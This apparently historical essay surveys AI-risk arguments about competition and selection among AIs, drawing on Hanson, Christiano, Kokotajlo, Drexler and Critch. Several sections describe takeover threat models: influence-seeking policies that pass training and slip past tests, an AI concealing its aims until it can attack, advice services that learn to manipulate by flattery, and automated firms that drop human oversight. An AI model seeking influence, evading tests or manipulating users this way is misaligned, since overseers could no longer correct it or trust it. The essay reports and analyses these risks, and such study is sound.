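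Hanson went on studying competition without recommending a ruler. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulations, or "ems". He assumed little regulation and applied ordinary economics and other social science to em wages, cities and friendships. Many ems would be short-lived copies made for one task, and most would descend from a few very productive people, which is another case of sorting. He knew that many readers would dislike such descendants. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he advised readers to look closely at how ems would live before deciding to "disown" them. That is good advice, although selection would favour ems who approved of such a life, as with the poor uploads in his 1994 essay.

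### Selection arguments outside the institutes

Some writers took selection seriously without being interested in emulations. The psychologist Susan Blackmore told the TED conference in 2008 that a third kind of replicator had joined genes and memes (ideas and habits that people copy from one another). She summed up her advice on her page about the talk, *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*, as "Don't think intelligence – think replicators!" In *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), Omohundro asked whether new technologies would lead to more cooperation or more conflict.

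Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, from 2013 or earlier, started from Spiegelman's experiments on RNA. Given everything it needed to copy itself, a viral RNA shrank from 4,500 units to 220 in 74 generations, because strands without the useless parts copied faster. Sotala feared that technology would similarly free minds from the conditions that made friendship and storytelling useful. AIs that didn't have to respect human life might defeat those that did. He mentioned Bostrom's singleton as a possible solution but expected it to fail. The analogy is loose, since people, unlike RNA, can decide to keep what they value. Sotala answered that someone else would then give those things up and outcompete them.

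*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) argues that only beings that are part of an evolutionary process want to keep existing. These could include a designed AI that later came under selection.

The essayist Tim Tyler is the most revealing case, because he thought about nearly everything in evolutionary terms and still expected one AI to win. His *Memetic Takeover* gives a version of Moravec's argument in which memes had gained better ways to copy themselves, from speech to writing to printing, but most still needed a human brain. Intelligent machines would remove that need. His *A New Kind of Evolution* describes deliberate engineering as a new form of evolution rather than the end of it.

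Yet Tyler, in *The Second Superintelligence*, expected the first superintelligence to spread everywhere before it met serious competition. The essay is undated, but it predicts a trillionaire by 2016, so he wrote it before then. He argued that AI companies would keep their programs on their own servers, where rivals can't easily copy them, and would avoid patents, which require inventors to publish. He added that antitrust officials had done fairly well against ordinary companies but had never faced a superintelligent one. He thought a long period of competition was possible if academics or an open-source project released the technology, though he considered this unlikely. Companies have since published the weights of many capable models, so an open release was more likely than he thought.

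In the scenario in Tyler's *Handicapped Superintelligence*, the winning AI could impose its own fitness function on everything beneath it. Natural selection would matter again only if the AI met aliens, and an AI that had to look after humans might then be at a disadvantage. Tyler offered this as a reason to think carefully before tying an AI's goals to humanity. People who care about humans for their own sake have little reason to accept this argument.

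### Was the neglect reasonable?

The best defence of MIRI's focus is that a singleton was likely and hardly anyone was working on how to give it good goals. But probability alone doesn't justify ignoring the alternative. If the two scenarios matter equally and each doubling of effort on either brings the same benefit, the best division of effort matches their probabilities. Researchers who thought a singleton 80 percent likely should then spend a fifth of their effort on a world without one. By this standard, Bostrom's one chapter in a long book is slightly too little, and a field with no such work would be badly unbalanced. A small institute could still specialise if others covered the rest.

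Researchers in other fields mostly didn't study competition among AIs. *Machines have culture too* (2013), a post on a blog about memetics, complained that academic theorists of cultural evolution were also ignoring machines, partly because they concentrated on the distant past. Hanson was one of the few economists working on AI competition at length. The topic was therefore at least as neglected as the problems in MIRI's agenda.

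The defence also depends on how soon the singleton forms. Bostrom's hypothesis didn't require a fast takeover, and Shulman warned that emulations might develop "quite inhuman values" before they managed to build a singleton. Even someone certain that a singleton would eventually form could have good reason to study the competition that would determine who built it.

A better argument for MIRI's choice to work on design first is that its research could help whether the future holds a single superintelligence or many competing AIs. Nobody can fill an economy with trustworthy AIs without knowing how to make one. But trustworthy AIs could still lose to cheaper rivals, so competition between AIs also needs to be studied.

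### Argument, institutions and readers

Arguments for a single winner partly explain why writers stopped analysing selection. Tyler had no attachment to MIRI's programme, and his whole approach favoured selection, but reasoning about trade secrets and rapid growth led him to expect a single winner. Anyone convinced by that reasoning had less cause to study a long competition. Such arguments can't explain why selection was on the institute's list in 2010 but missing from its agenda in 2014, because Soares and Fallenstein didn't argue against it. They chose problems that mathematicians could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that specifically concerned the design of safe AI. The last condition excluded most questions about markets and populations, however important they were.

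MIRI's choices then influenced others. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, described MIRI hiring a stream of young mathematicians to prove theorems inspired by Yudkowsky's ideas, and having a great deal of contact with Bostrom's institute at Oxford. MIRI's next agenda, by Taylor et al. (2016), arranged eight research areas around giving an AI the right goals and limiting the harm from mistakes in those goals. Mallah (2017), in a broad survey of safety research for the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, acknowledged borrowing heavily from both MIRI agendas.

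Selection was easier to leave out because writers discussed emulations separately from AI written from scratch. Shulman and Hanson wrote about selection among emulations, as did Bostrom in much of his chapter. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from the institute, left out AI based on human minds "for space reasons". Researchers who expected people to write AI from scratch could therefore treat selection as a problem with emulations, even though companies can copy any kind of program and customers can choose among them.

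There is less evidence about readers. Goertzel found nearly all the core ideas of Bostrom's book in Yudkowsky's earlier or contemporary work. That description fits the chapters on controlling one AI much better than the multipolar chapter, whose first part the reading group called "fairly Robin Hanson themed". But Goertzel reviewed only the book's claims about existential risk, which he said had attracted the most media attention. Readers who came to the book through that coverage might well have thought it was only about one dangerous AI.

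Alexander's essay was very popular among LessWrong readers, so lack of interest in selection can't be the whole explanation. A reader who accepted both his warning and his remedy would take selection seriously but still conclude that the most useful thing to study was how to give one AI the right goals.

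## Why did critics in 2019 to 2021 doubt the single-agent picture?

In 2018, four years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Paul Christiano argued in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that the picture of one AI overpowering an unprepared world left out the AIs that would come just before it. Several years of criticism followed, much of it from people also worried about AI. Critics questioned whether the leading AI would be far ahead of its rivals and whether advanced AI had to be an agent with goals of its own.

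### The AI just before the decisive one

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI would also transform the world, making the economy grow almost as fast and armies almost as strong as the better one would. A machine that could have conquered the world of 2018 would therefore arrive in a world where companies and governments already had machines nearly as capable. AI could still improve very quickly, but the leader's advantage would be much less likely to become decisive.

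Christiano called this a *slow takeoff*, which is a misleading name. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. In a fast takeoff, growth would go from 3 percent to 3,000 percent a year without a period of 30 percent growth in between.

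He thought most technologies had developed gradually, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He considered the best argument against him to be that humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees with fairly similar brains. He answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for usefulness or scientific ability, so a small change could produce a huge jump in both. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful all along, which should make progress smoother.

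A reply in the online discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepted that simple changes to chimpanzees probably had made such a difference. On this view, the question is whether AI developers would overlook equally simple and powerful changes. Developers who try every promising change as soon as they can are unlikely to miss a very large one for long.

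A transcript from Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) begins with Yudkowsky going through *Takeoff Speeds* line by line. He mostly accepted the first step and rejected the second. He argued that an AI could contain 19 of the 20 ideas behind a later one without having 95 percent of its effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. Thresholds can matter too, because an AI that could hide 95 percent of what its actions meant would expect to get caught and would wait, while one that could hide everything might attack.

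Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep useful AI out of much of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if officials take months to approve it. He therefore thought the economy might grow at an ordinary 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

His examples show that Christiano's second step can fail. AlphaGo is less persuasive as a guide to the whole economy, which depends on thousands of skills, so a jump in one may hardly show. The point about regulation is stronger, but it concerns whether the public would see AI's effects. Several companies could have nearly equal AIs in their laboratories while economic growth stayed flat, and the leader would still face capable rivals. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

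### Sudden arrival and sudden growth

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, thought that people had treated two separate claims as one. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) used "sudden emergence" for the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will appear abruptly. He used "explosive aftermath" for the claim that AGI's abilities will increase rapidly once it exists. He found sudden emergence the less likely of the two.

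Good's intelligence explosion is the rapid improvement that would follow the arrival of AGI. Someone who accepts the idea can still expect five companies to reach AGI within a few weeks of each other, after years of near misses, and then all improve rapidly together. Or one company might reach AGI by surprise but find it hard to improve, which would give rivals years to copy it. A single winner is most likely if one company reaches AGI by surprise and can then improve it rapidly.

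Garfinkel called the older picture "brain in a box" in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. The name fits a scenario in which one machine has general intelligence while everyone else has only narrow tools.

History gives some support to his doubts about sudden emergence. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem rare. It called the arguments that AGI would be different "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

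Progress without jumps can still be too fast for anyone to respond. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also distinguishes speed from discontinuity. An ability that doubles every week never jumps, but it grows about 67 million times over in the six months a parliament might need to pass a law. So even if Garfinkel was right about sudden emergence, part of the older argument for worrying about speed still holds.

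### How long a lead has to be

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's gradual picture for the sake of argument. He still gave a more than 30 percent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo drew his evidence from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could keep shooting down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. But no country ever got that far ahead, because several advanced together and kept each other in check.

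Christiano expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, 30 years of progress would take about four months to three years, so Kokotajlo reasoned that a lead of that length might be enough. He thought leads of about a year were already normal in technology. A company also wouldn't have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone's public discoveries as well as its own secret ones.

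Kokotajlo gave two reasons why the leader might keep its secrets. First, it could live on its investors' money for years without selling anything, much as DeepMind did while losing around a billion dollars a year. Second, leaks and spying depend on people, so he expected them to speed up less than research. England had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought a company could keep secrets more easily than a whole economy could.

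In January 2021, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* conceded, "My original argument was wrong". The review said the argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company must be 30 years ahead of its nearest rival to take over the world, and that the rival gains 100 ideas a year. A leader with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead and would need 3,000 to take over. Then everyone starts innovating ten times faster. A three-year lead is now enough, but the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, so that lead still takes 3,000 secret ideas. The leader's original 300 now put it less than four months ahead. It still needs ten times as many secret ideas as it started with, so the faster pace hasn't brought it any closer to taking over.

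The leader also makes discoveries faster as the pace rises. If every project relied entirely on its own secret ideas, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead. Kokotajlo compared this to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and speed up. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, its rivals get those ideas too, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

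Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible if one company did about 30 percent of the research that mattered. Such a company might not need to fight, because it could gain control of a government through lobbying and persuasion. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war, but he doubted that a company could. So a single winner remained possible in a gradual takeoff, but speed alone no longer made it likely.

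### AI as a set of services

Eric Drexler, who had earlier compared how well organisms and machines can evolve, attacked a different part of the picture. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, denied that an intelligence explosion needs an agent that rewrites itself. His argument is short:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
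3. So advances in AI will automate and speed up AI research too.

This argument does not require a machine that improves itself, because different programs could contribute to making new ones. One might design chips, another might search for better training methods, and a third might write tests. Drexler pointed out that researchers in 2017 already had programs that discovered better designs for neural networks, though people still had to decide where the programs should look.

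He expected this process to lead to *comprehensive AI services*, a collection of systems that together can do any task, including developing new services. His main example was translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job is to turn one text into another and then stop. If developers reward it for speed as well as quality, it gains nothing by spending computing power on anything else. The drives Omohundro described, to protect itself and gather resources, would only make it worse at translating.

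Keeping development separate from use also makes testing easier. Developers can test a finished translator for months before releasing it, but an agent that keeps rewriting itself may soon be quite different from the version they tested.

Drexler accepted that people would want some agents, meaning systems that plan and act in the world. He thought highly capable services could come before superintelligent agents and then help restrain them. A dangerous agent would then face security systems as intelligent as itself. If so, superintelligence alone wouldn't let an agent take control of everyone else.

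Drexler accepted much of the older case, including that research could speed itself up explosively. He wrote in section headings that accelerating progress "could lead to strong centralization of capabilities" and that AI could provide decisive strategic advantages. So someone could accept his whole argument about services and still expect a single company or government to take over the world by owning the best ones. In that case, the goals of the people in charge would matter most.

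### Would agents outcompete services?

A natural reply to Drexler is that agents will push bounded services out of the market even if services can do everything. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed Drexler's model with him over several months, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that he thought the model was important but was sceptical of many of its conclusions.

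The economic case for agents is that people would pay a lot for an AI they could tell to go and earn money. A collection of services could supply every skill the job required, but the owner would still have to decide which to use and when. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trading firm whose AI acts alone grows 3 percent a month, and one whose AI waits for human approval grows 2 percent. If they start at the same size, the first is more than three times as large after ten years.

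Drexler answered that speed matters mainly for tactical decisions, such as how to respond to an attack. He accepted that competition could push people to hand these over to AI. For strategic decisions, he argued, quality matters more than speed, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could just as well suggest excellent options to a human. He therefore expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

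This argument is convincing for a government choosing a defence policy, because the government loses little if people take an extra week to think. It is less convincing for the trading firm, whose strategy may consist of thousands of quick choices. Managers' desire to keep control isn't enough either, since those who keep it may lose business to those who give it up.

Drexler's critics replied that agents will win, which is itself a selection argument. Firms differ in how much they delegate to AI. Those that delegate more grow faster and others imitate them, so delegation becomes common regardless of what most managers would have preferred. The critics needed this kind of reasoning to defend the view that advanced AI will consist of agents, although the single-agent picture had made such reasoning seem unimportant. Their argument also has the usual weaknesses of selection arguments. For example,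 if the law made firms pay for all the harm their agents did, and insurance cost them 1 percent of their capital a month, the firms that delegate more would lose their advantage.

Selection could also act on services that never become agents. Drexler suggested studying how "evolutionary pressures" might produce harmful strategic behaviour in systems that don't look like agents. He also warned that competition might favour AIs whose messages are perversely appealing.

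For example, suppose two advice services each answer a question and then stop. One flatters its users slightly, so they come back more often, and its developer trains the next version on the answers users liked best. After a dozen versions, the service may be very good at manipulating people, although no version had the goal of attracting users.

Ngo later restated the case for AI risk in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), comparing advanced AIs to a second intelligent species. He argued that people may build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans and act as agents with large-scale goals that conflict with ours, and that these AIs could end up controlling the future. He didn't think intelligence alone would make an AI an agent, since that would depend partly on how people trained it. His argument also doesn't require one AI to defeat all the others. Humans came to dominate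 chimpanzees collectively, and AIs could gain control in the same way. The older worry about an AI's goals therefore still applies, but to a population of AIs.

### Gradual takeoff without selection

Gradual AI development would give competition more time to affect which AIs survive, but this doesn't by itself show that selection will determine which AIs or values last. A government or an alliance could take control of AI development over several years and decide which systems anyone may copy. Customers and regulators could act as breeders and favour careful AIs. Or nearly every company might rent the same few models, leaving little variation for selection to act on.

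The number of rounds also matters. If companies replace their AIs once a year, a four-year takeoff allows only four rounds. A type of AI that starts at 1 percent of the population and grows twice as fast as the rest each round would reach about 14 percent, and one that starts at one in a million would still be negligible. Weekly rounds would be enough. In the earlier example of Slow and Fast, a 10 percent advantage took Fast from one in a million to half the population in under three years.

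## What dangers did critics see in a world of many AIs?

Between 2019 and 2021, several researchers described catastrophes in which no single AI takes control. Some of these catastrophes result from selection, in which a harmful type of AI or company spreads at the expense of others. Others result from failed coordination, in which the same people stay in charge but can't agree to stop doing something that hurts them all. The remedy depends on the cause. Alexander's fish farmers could keep their lake clean with an enforceable agreement among themselves, but if careless farms were spreading, the agreement would also have to bind every newcomer.

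### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the usual division of AI dangers into misuse and accidents. Someone who fakes a video to disrupt an election is misusing AI, and a self-driving car that misreads the road causes an accident. In both cases, investigators look for one person or system that could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations, changing one party's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what triggered the slide.

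Critics used the word *structural* for dangers that could arise without anyone misusing a technology and without it malfunctioning. Their example was the railways before the First World War. On one well-known account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so even governments that only wanted to defend themselves felt they had to act early. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. AI could have a similar effect if it became good at tracking missiles and submarines. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might strike first, even if neither side had any AI weapons.

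Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared frequent braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

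This argument is about incentives and coordination, not selection. The Uber engineers changed their own behaviour rather than being replaced by a less careful team. But they were afraid of being shut down, so the threat of selection can change people's behaviour before anyone is removed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought governments could often correct such pressures at home through regulation and liability. There is no higher authority to do this for countries, but they had agreed on treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

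### Where selection enters Christiano's account

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described two ways people could lose control without one AI suddenly overpowering everyone. In one, which he summarised as "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but not at reaching the goals they care about. For example, a police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime. AI used to lower the reported figure may at first prevent crime, but later it may lower it further by hiding failures and intimidating people who complain. Companies, investors and legislators have the same problem with their own measures. People keep correcting the measures until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand.

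This part of Christiano's argument combines selection with failed coordination. Trial and error selects the strategies that score best, as breeders select hens, but people have chosen a bad standard for scoring them. Christiano also expected a country that tried to slow down alone to fall behind economically and militarily, so countries would have to slow down together.

Selection is more important in the other part, "going out with a bang". It begins inside training, where developers try out huge numbers of *policies* (ways of choosing what to do) and keep improving the ones that score well. The argument goes as follows:

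1. Some of these policies may seek influence for its own sake.
2. An influence-seeking policy that understands its situation will do its assigned job well, because people give more power to systems that perform well.
3. It therefore scores as well as a policy that simply wants to do the job, and training doesn't remove it.
4. After deployment, systems that try to expand their influence tend to gain more of it, unless competitors or people hold them back.
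5. Once so much depends on AI that society couldn't recover if many systems failed together, the influence-seekers have less reason to keep behaving well.

Influence-seeking policies can survive training without being favoured over honest ones, as long as selection can't distinguish the two. Christiano said he didn't know how common they would be, since that depends on which policies the search happens to find. He worried that many different goals would make a policy seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. But developers improve policies gradually, so an honest policy might do well before any influence-seeker was clever enough to compete with it. In deployment, selection does favour influence-seekers, because their behaviour gains them influence.

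Testing can reduce the number of influence-seeking systems while making those that remain harder to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 such systems are clumsy and 100 are good at seeming harmless. A test catches 90 percent of the clumsy ones and 10 percent of the others. That leaves 180 systems, half of which are good at seeming harmless, compared with a tenth before. If developers build the next generation from the survivors, the same test will work less well.

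A reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a general breakdown, so they should police each other. World leaders, for example, could all launch coups at once, but nobody expects them to. Someone replied that many Chinese military commanders did something similar, without an elaborate agreement, when they became warlords in the early twentieth century. The objection is strong while a system can gain more from keeping its place in the existing order than from breaking it, but weaker if the system expects humans to take its influence away later.

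Christiano wrote that the same basic problems could arise inside one laboratory if progress was fast enough, or across a whole economy if it was slower, so his argument doesn't require many AIs. A Vox journalist took "influence" in his argument to mean skill at persuading people. A commenter replied that the argument was about why living things are adapted to survive and expand, since whatever tries to increase its power and numbers tends to do so. Christiano agreed that the journalist had made this mistake.

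### Several people and several AIs

Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, wanted researchers to pay more attention to cases involving more than one AI or more than one owner. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorted research on delegating work to AI by how many people or organisations gave the instructions and how many AIs carried them out. The examples in this table are invented.

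| | One AI | Several AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or organisation** | *single/single*: a doctor and a diagnostic program | *single/multi*: a company and its delivery robots |
| **Several people or organisations** | *multi/single*: ten countries sharing a climate model | *multi/multi*: rival banks, each with its own trading programs |

Every bank's trading program might do exactly what its bank wants, but the programs could still cause a crash together. Critch and Krueger therefore questioned whether it would be enough to solve the single/single case, in which one AI system serves one stakeholder. Even so, only four of their 29 research directions come under multi/multi, in which many systems serve many stakeholders, compared with 12 under single/single.

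Critch and Krueger listed several social conditions that could make a disaster more likely, including unsafe races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, and human enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on machines. A race is a coordination problem, because every developer might prefer that they all slow down. Displacement can also involve selection, if businesses that replace their workers grow at the expense of those that don't. Critch and Krueger said they weren't predicting any of this, only trying to show researchers what to work on.

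*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) took a hopeful approach to the multi/multi case. It proposed a field that would use AI research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and named four abilities this requires: understanding others, communicating, making believable commitments and building institutions.

One of their examples shows why commitment matters. A driver is waiting for someone to pull out of a parking space, and the cars behind can't get past. The driver would let them through, but one of them might take the space. Everyone would be better off if the drivers behind could prove that they wouldn't take it. Self-driving cars might be able to do this, because their makers could build the promise into the software.

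Dafoe and colleagues warned that cooperative skills could also do harm. A group that cooperates well can shut others out, and the ability to make believable promises can also be used to make believable threats.

Dafoe and colleagues wanted to prevent failures of coordination. Evolution appears in their introduction mainly as part of the history of cooperation. Biologists describe how genes, cells and then whole animals formed larger cooperating groups, which required, for example, some restraint on selfish cells. This history suggests a way to limit selection without a single ruler. But it leaves open whether cooperative AIs would spread, since an AI that breaks its promises could do better wherever others can't detect the cheating. The institutions Dafoe and colleagues wanted would have to keep cheaters from gaining an advantage as well as make cooperation possible.

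### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the main cause. The first goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that lets software plan and use language well. Rival companies use it to sell "management assistants", which turn out to be able to do nearly all of a manager's job.
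2. Companies that don't use the software much fall behind, so the rest adopt more of it.
3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and increasingly trade with each other. Some mine materials, some build, and some use robots to make almost anything. Together they can operate without buying from anyone outside the group, which Critch called the *production web*.
4. One of them produces software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers and given them generous payments.
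5. People receive huge quantities of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts find it hard to identify any harm while prices are so low.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then, everyone depends on the companies' facilities, which are also well defended.
7. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and the machines don't.

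No single company or AI ever seizes power. Critch then changed the details but kept the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with loose rules attract so much business that stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance.

He called a process like this *robust* because it continues when something disturbs one of the participants, and *agent-agnostic* because it doesn't matter much who carries out each step. His example was a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, no matter who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had contributed to the idea, explained that we may learn more from the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, than from what any particular firm does.

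Critch's story combines selection and failed coordination. Automated companies grow and others copy them, and he wrote of "competitive pressures selecting for agents" that produce things faster. Companies and governments also fail to agree on limits that would benefit them all. He therefore recommended both giving AIs a strong preference for keeping humans alive and reducing the competitive pressure.

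The story assumes that competition is very efficient. A reviewer pointed out that big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against companies they dislike. These factors affect the speed of the shift to automated companies more than its direction, as long as those companies have a lasting advantage. But a twenty-year delay would give governments much more time to respond.

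### Would loyal AIs prevent it?

In the comments, Christiano asked why companies would let their own shareholders die. He argued that an AI *aligned* with its owners, meaning one that was trying to do what they wanted, would compete hard and then use the proceeds for their benefit. When food ran short, it would work as hard at growing food as at building factories. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, also thought the management assistants were misaligned in the usual sense.

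Critch answered that the AIs could start out well aligned and become less so through decisions their owners approved. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first checks regularly with the board that it is doing what they want. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop making them. The AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but no board can safely stop unless the others do too.

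He also thought of alignment as a matter of degree, and pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is less than 10^-43. The comparison works only if errors are permanent and compound. If the board corrected them every month, they wouldn't accumulate, so much depends on whether companies can afford the checks.

Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its owners happy for now while drifting from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. A loyal AI would act quickly and still hand back the owners' property when they asked. On this view, Critch's story is a reason for better alignment research, because owners who didn't need to check on their AI so often would lose less by being careful.

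Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how strong selection would be. Critch thought that companies whose only purpose was to acquire more resources would tend to beat those that also valued, say, people's relationships with their children. Christiano thought they would win very slowly. He estimated that if someone saved 95 percent of their income in an economy that saved 99 percent on average, their share of the economy would fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000-fold.

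The loss may be even smaller. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, the saver's wealth multiplies by 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, while their share falls by about 31 percent. Christiano expected the main danger to come from wars and insecure property, not from peaceful saving.

Critch accepted that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group within one of them cares only about efficient business, and its companies make that culture richer than the other, which then copies those companies. Critch feared that the business-minded groups in the two cultures would cooperate with each other better than the cultures themselves did, because the groups all wanted the same simple thing.

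Christiano asked why they would. An American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese widget makers would lose money, so selection would work against it even if the widget industry as a whole grew. Yudkowsky had used his "Frodo gene" to make the same point, that a trait doesn't spread by benefiting everyone equally. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. This is true, but Christiano had the stronger argument on this point because ordinary aligned companies could make the same deal.

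Carl Shulman added that a handful of governments had the power to force a slowdown and were few enough to reach an agreement. He expected these governments to stop the competition if their AIs were honest enough to warn them that it was about to kill everyone, including them. He thought that making each AI reasonably loyal and honest would remove most of the risk. He accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put the chance of extinction from two or more cultures gradually giving up control at 10 percent or more this century, and the chance of one AI or power taking over the world at about 3 percent at most.

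Aligning each AI with its owner would therefore make Critch's ending much less likely, because in it the companies' owners die along with everyone else. It would do less for people who own no shares. An AI aligned with its shareholders could leave the rest of humanity with a shrinking share of the world's wealth, or pollute their water, without disobeying its owners. Critch agreed that alignment was needed but thought companies were already working on it for their own benefit and would neglect cooperation.

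Christiano thought people could lose control to many AIs at once. He said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done. Together, the AIs would also be strong enough to stop people from reversing the decision.

### Revived or rediscovered?

The sources these writers credited suggest that they mostly came to selection arguments in new ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew on the study of war and international politics, and wanted more historians and social scientists to work on AI. Christiano wrote that none of his concerns were new, but he compared training to economies and ecosystems without crediting Hanson, Moravec or Bostrom. Dafoe and colleagues cited biologists on how cooperation evolved, a different subject from the question of which machines will win a competition.

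Critch gave the fullest account of the earlier work that influenced him. He listed the 2013 model of a race between AI developers by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and two essays by Scott Alexander, including *Meditations on Moloch*. He didn't list Hanson's uploads, Moravec's robot companies or Bostrom's 2004 paper, although the idea of a company handing its management to software closely resembles Bostrom's idea of uploads renting an executive module. Some of those older ideas probably reached him through Alexander, who had written about Hanson and Bostrom.

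Other parts look like rediscovery. Critch wrote that he had only recently learned that sociologists use the word "field" for a social setting that explains how people in it behave. When a reader mentioned *Autofac*, Philip K. Dick's 1955 story about automated factories, Critch said he hadn't read it. Another reader pointed out that in 2018 Kaj Sotala had described companies and states competing to reduce human control, and that he and a co-author had made a similar argument in 2015. The political scientists' work on structural risk also overlapped with Critch's. A 2022 post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treated one kind of structural risk as essentially the same idea as his agent-agnostic process.

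The older arguments returned more directly in the comments, through people who had been making them for years. Christiano referred to Shulman's work when he argued that preserving human values would require little sacrifice, even over cosmological time. Critch's claim that groups whose members share the same values might outcompete divided ones came from Wei Dai, who had questioned Hanson on the Extropians list in 1998 about his colonists.
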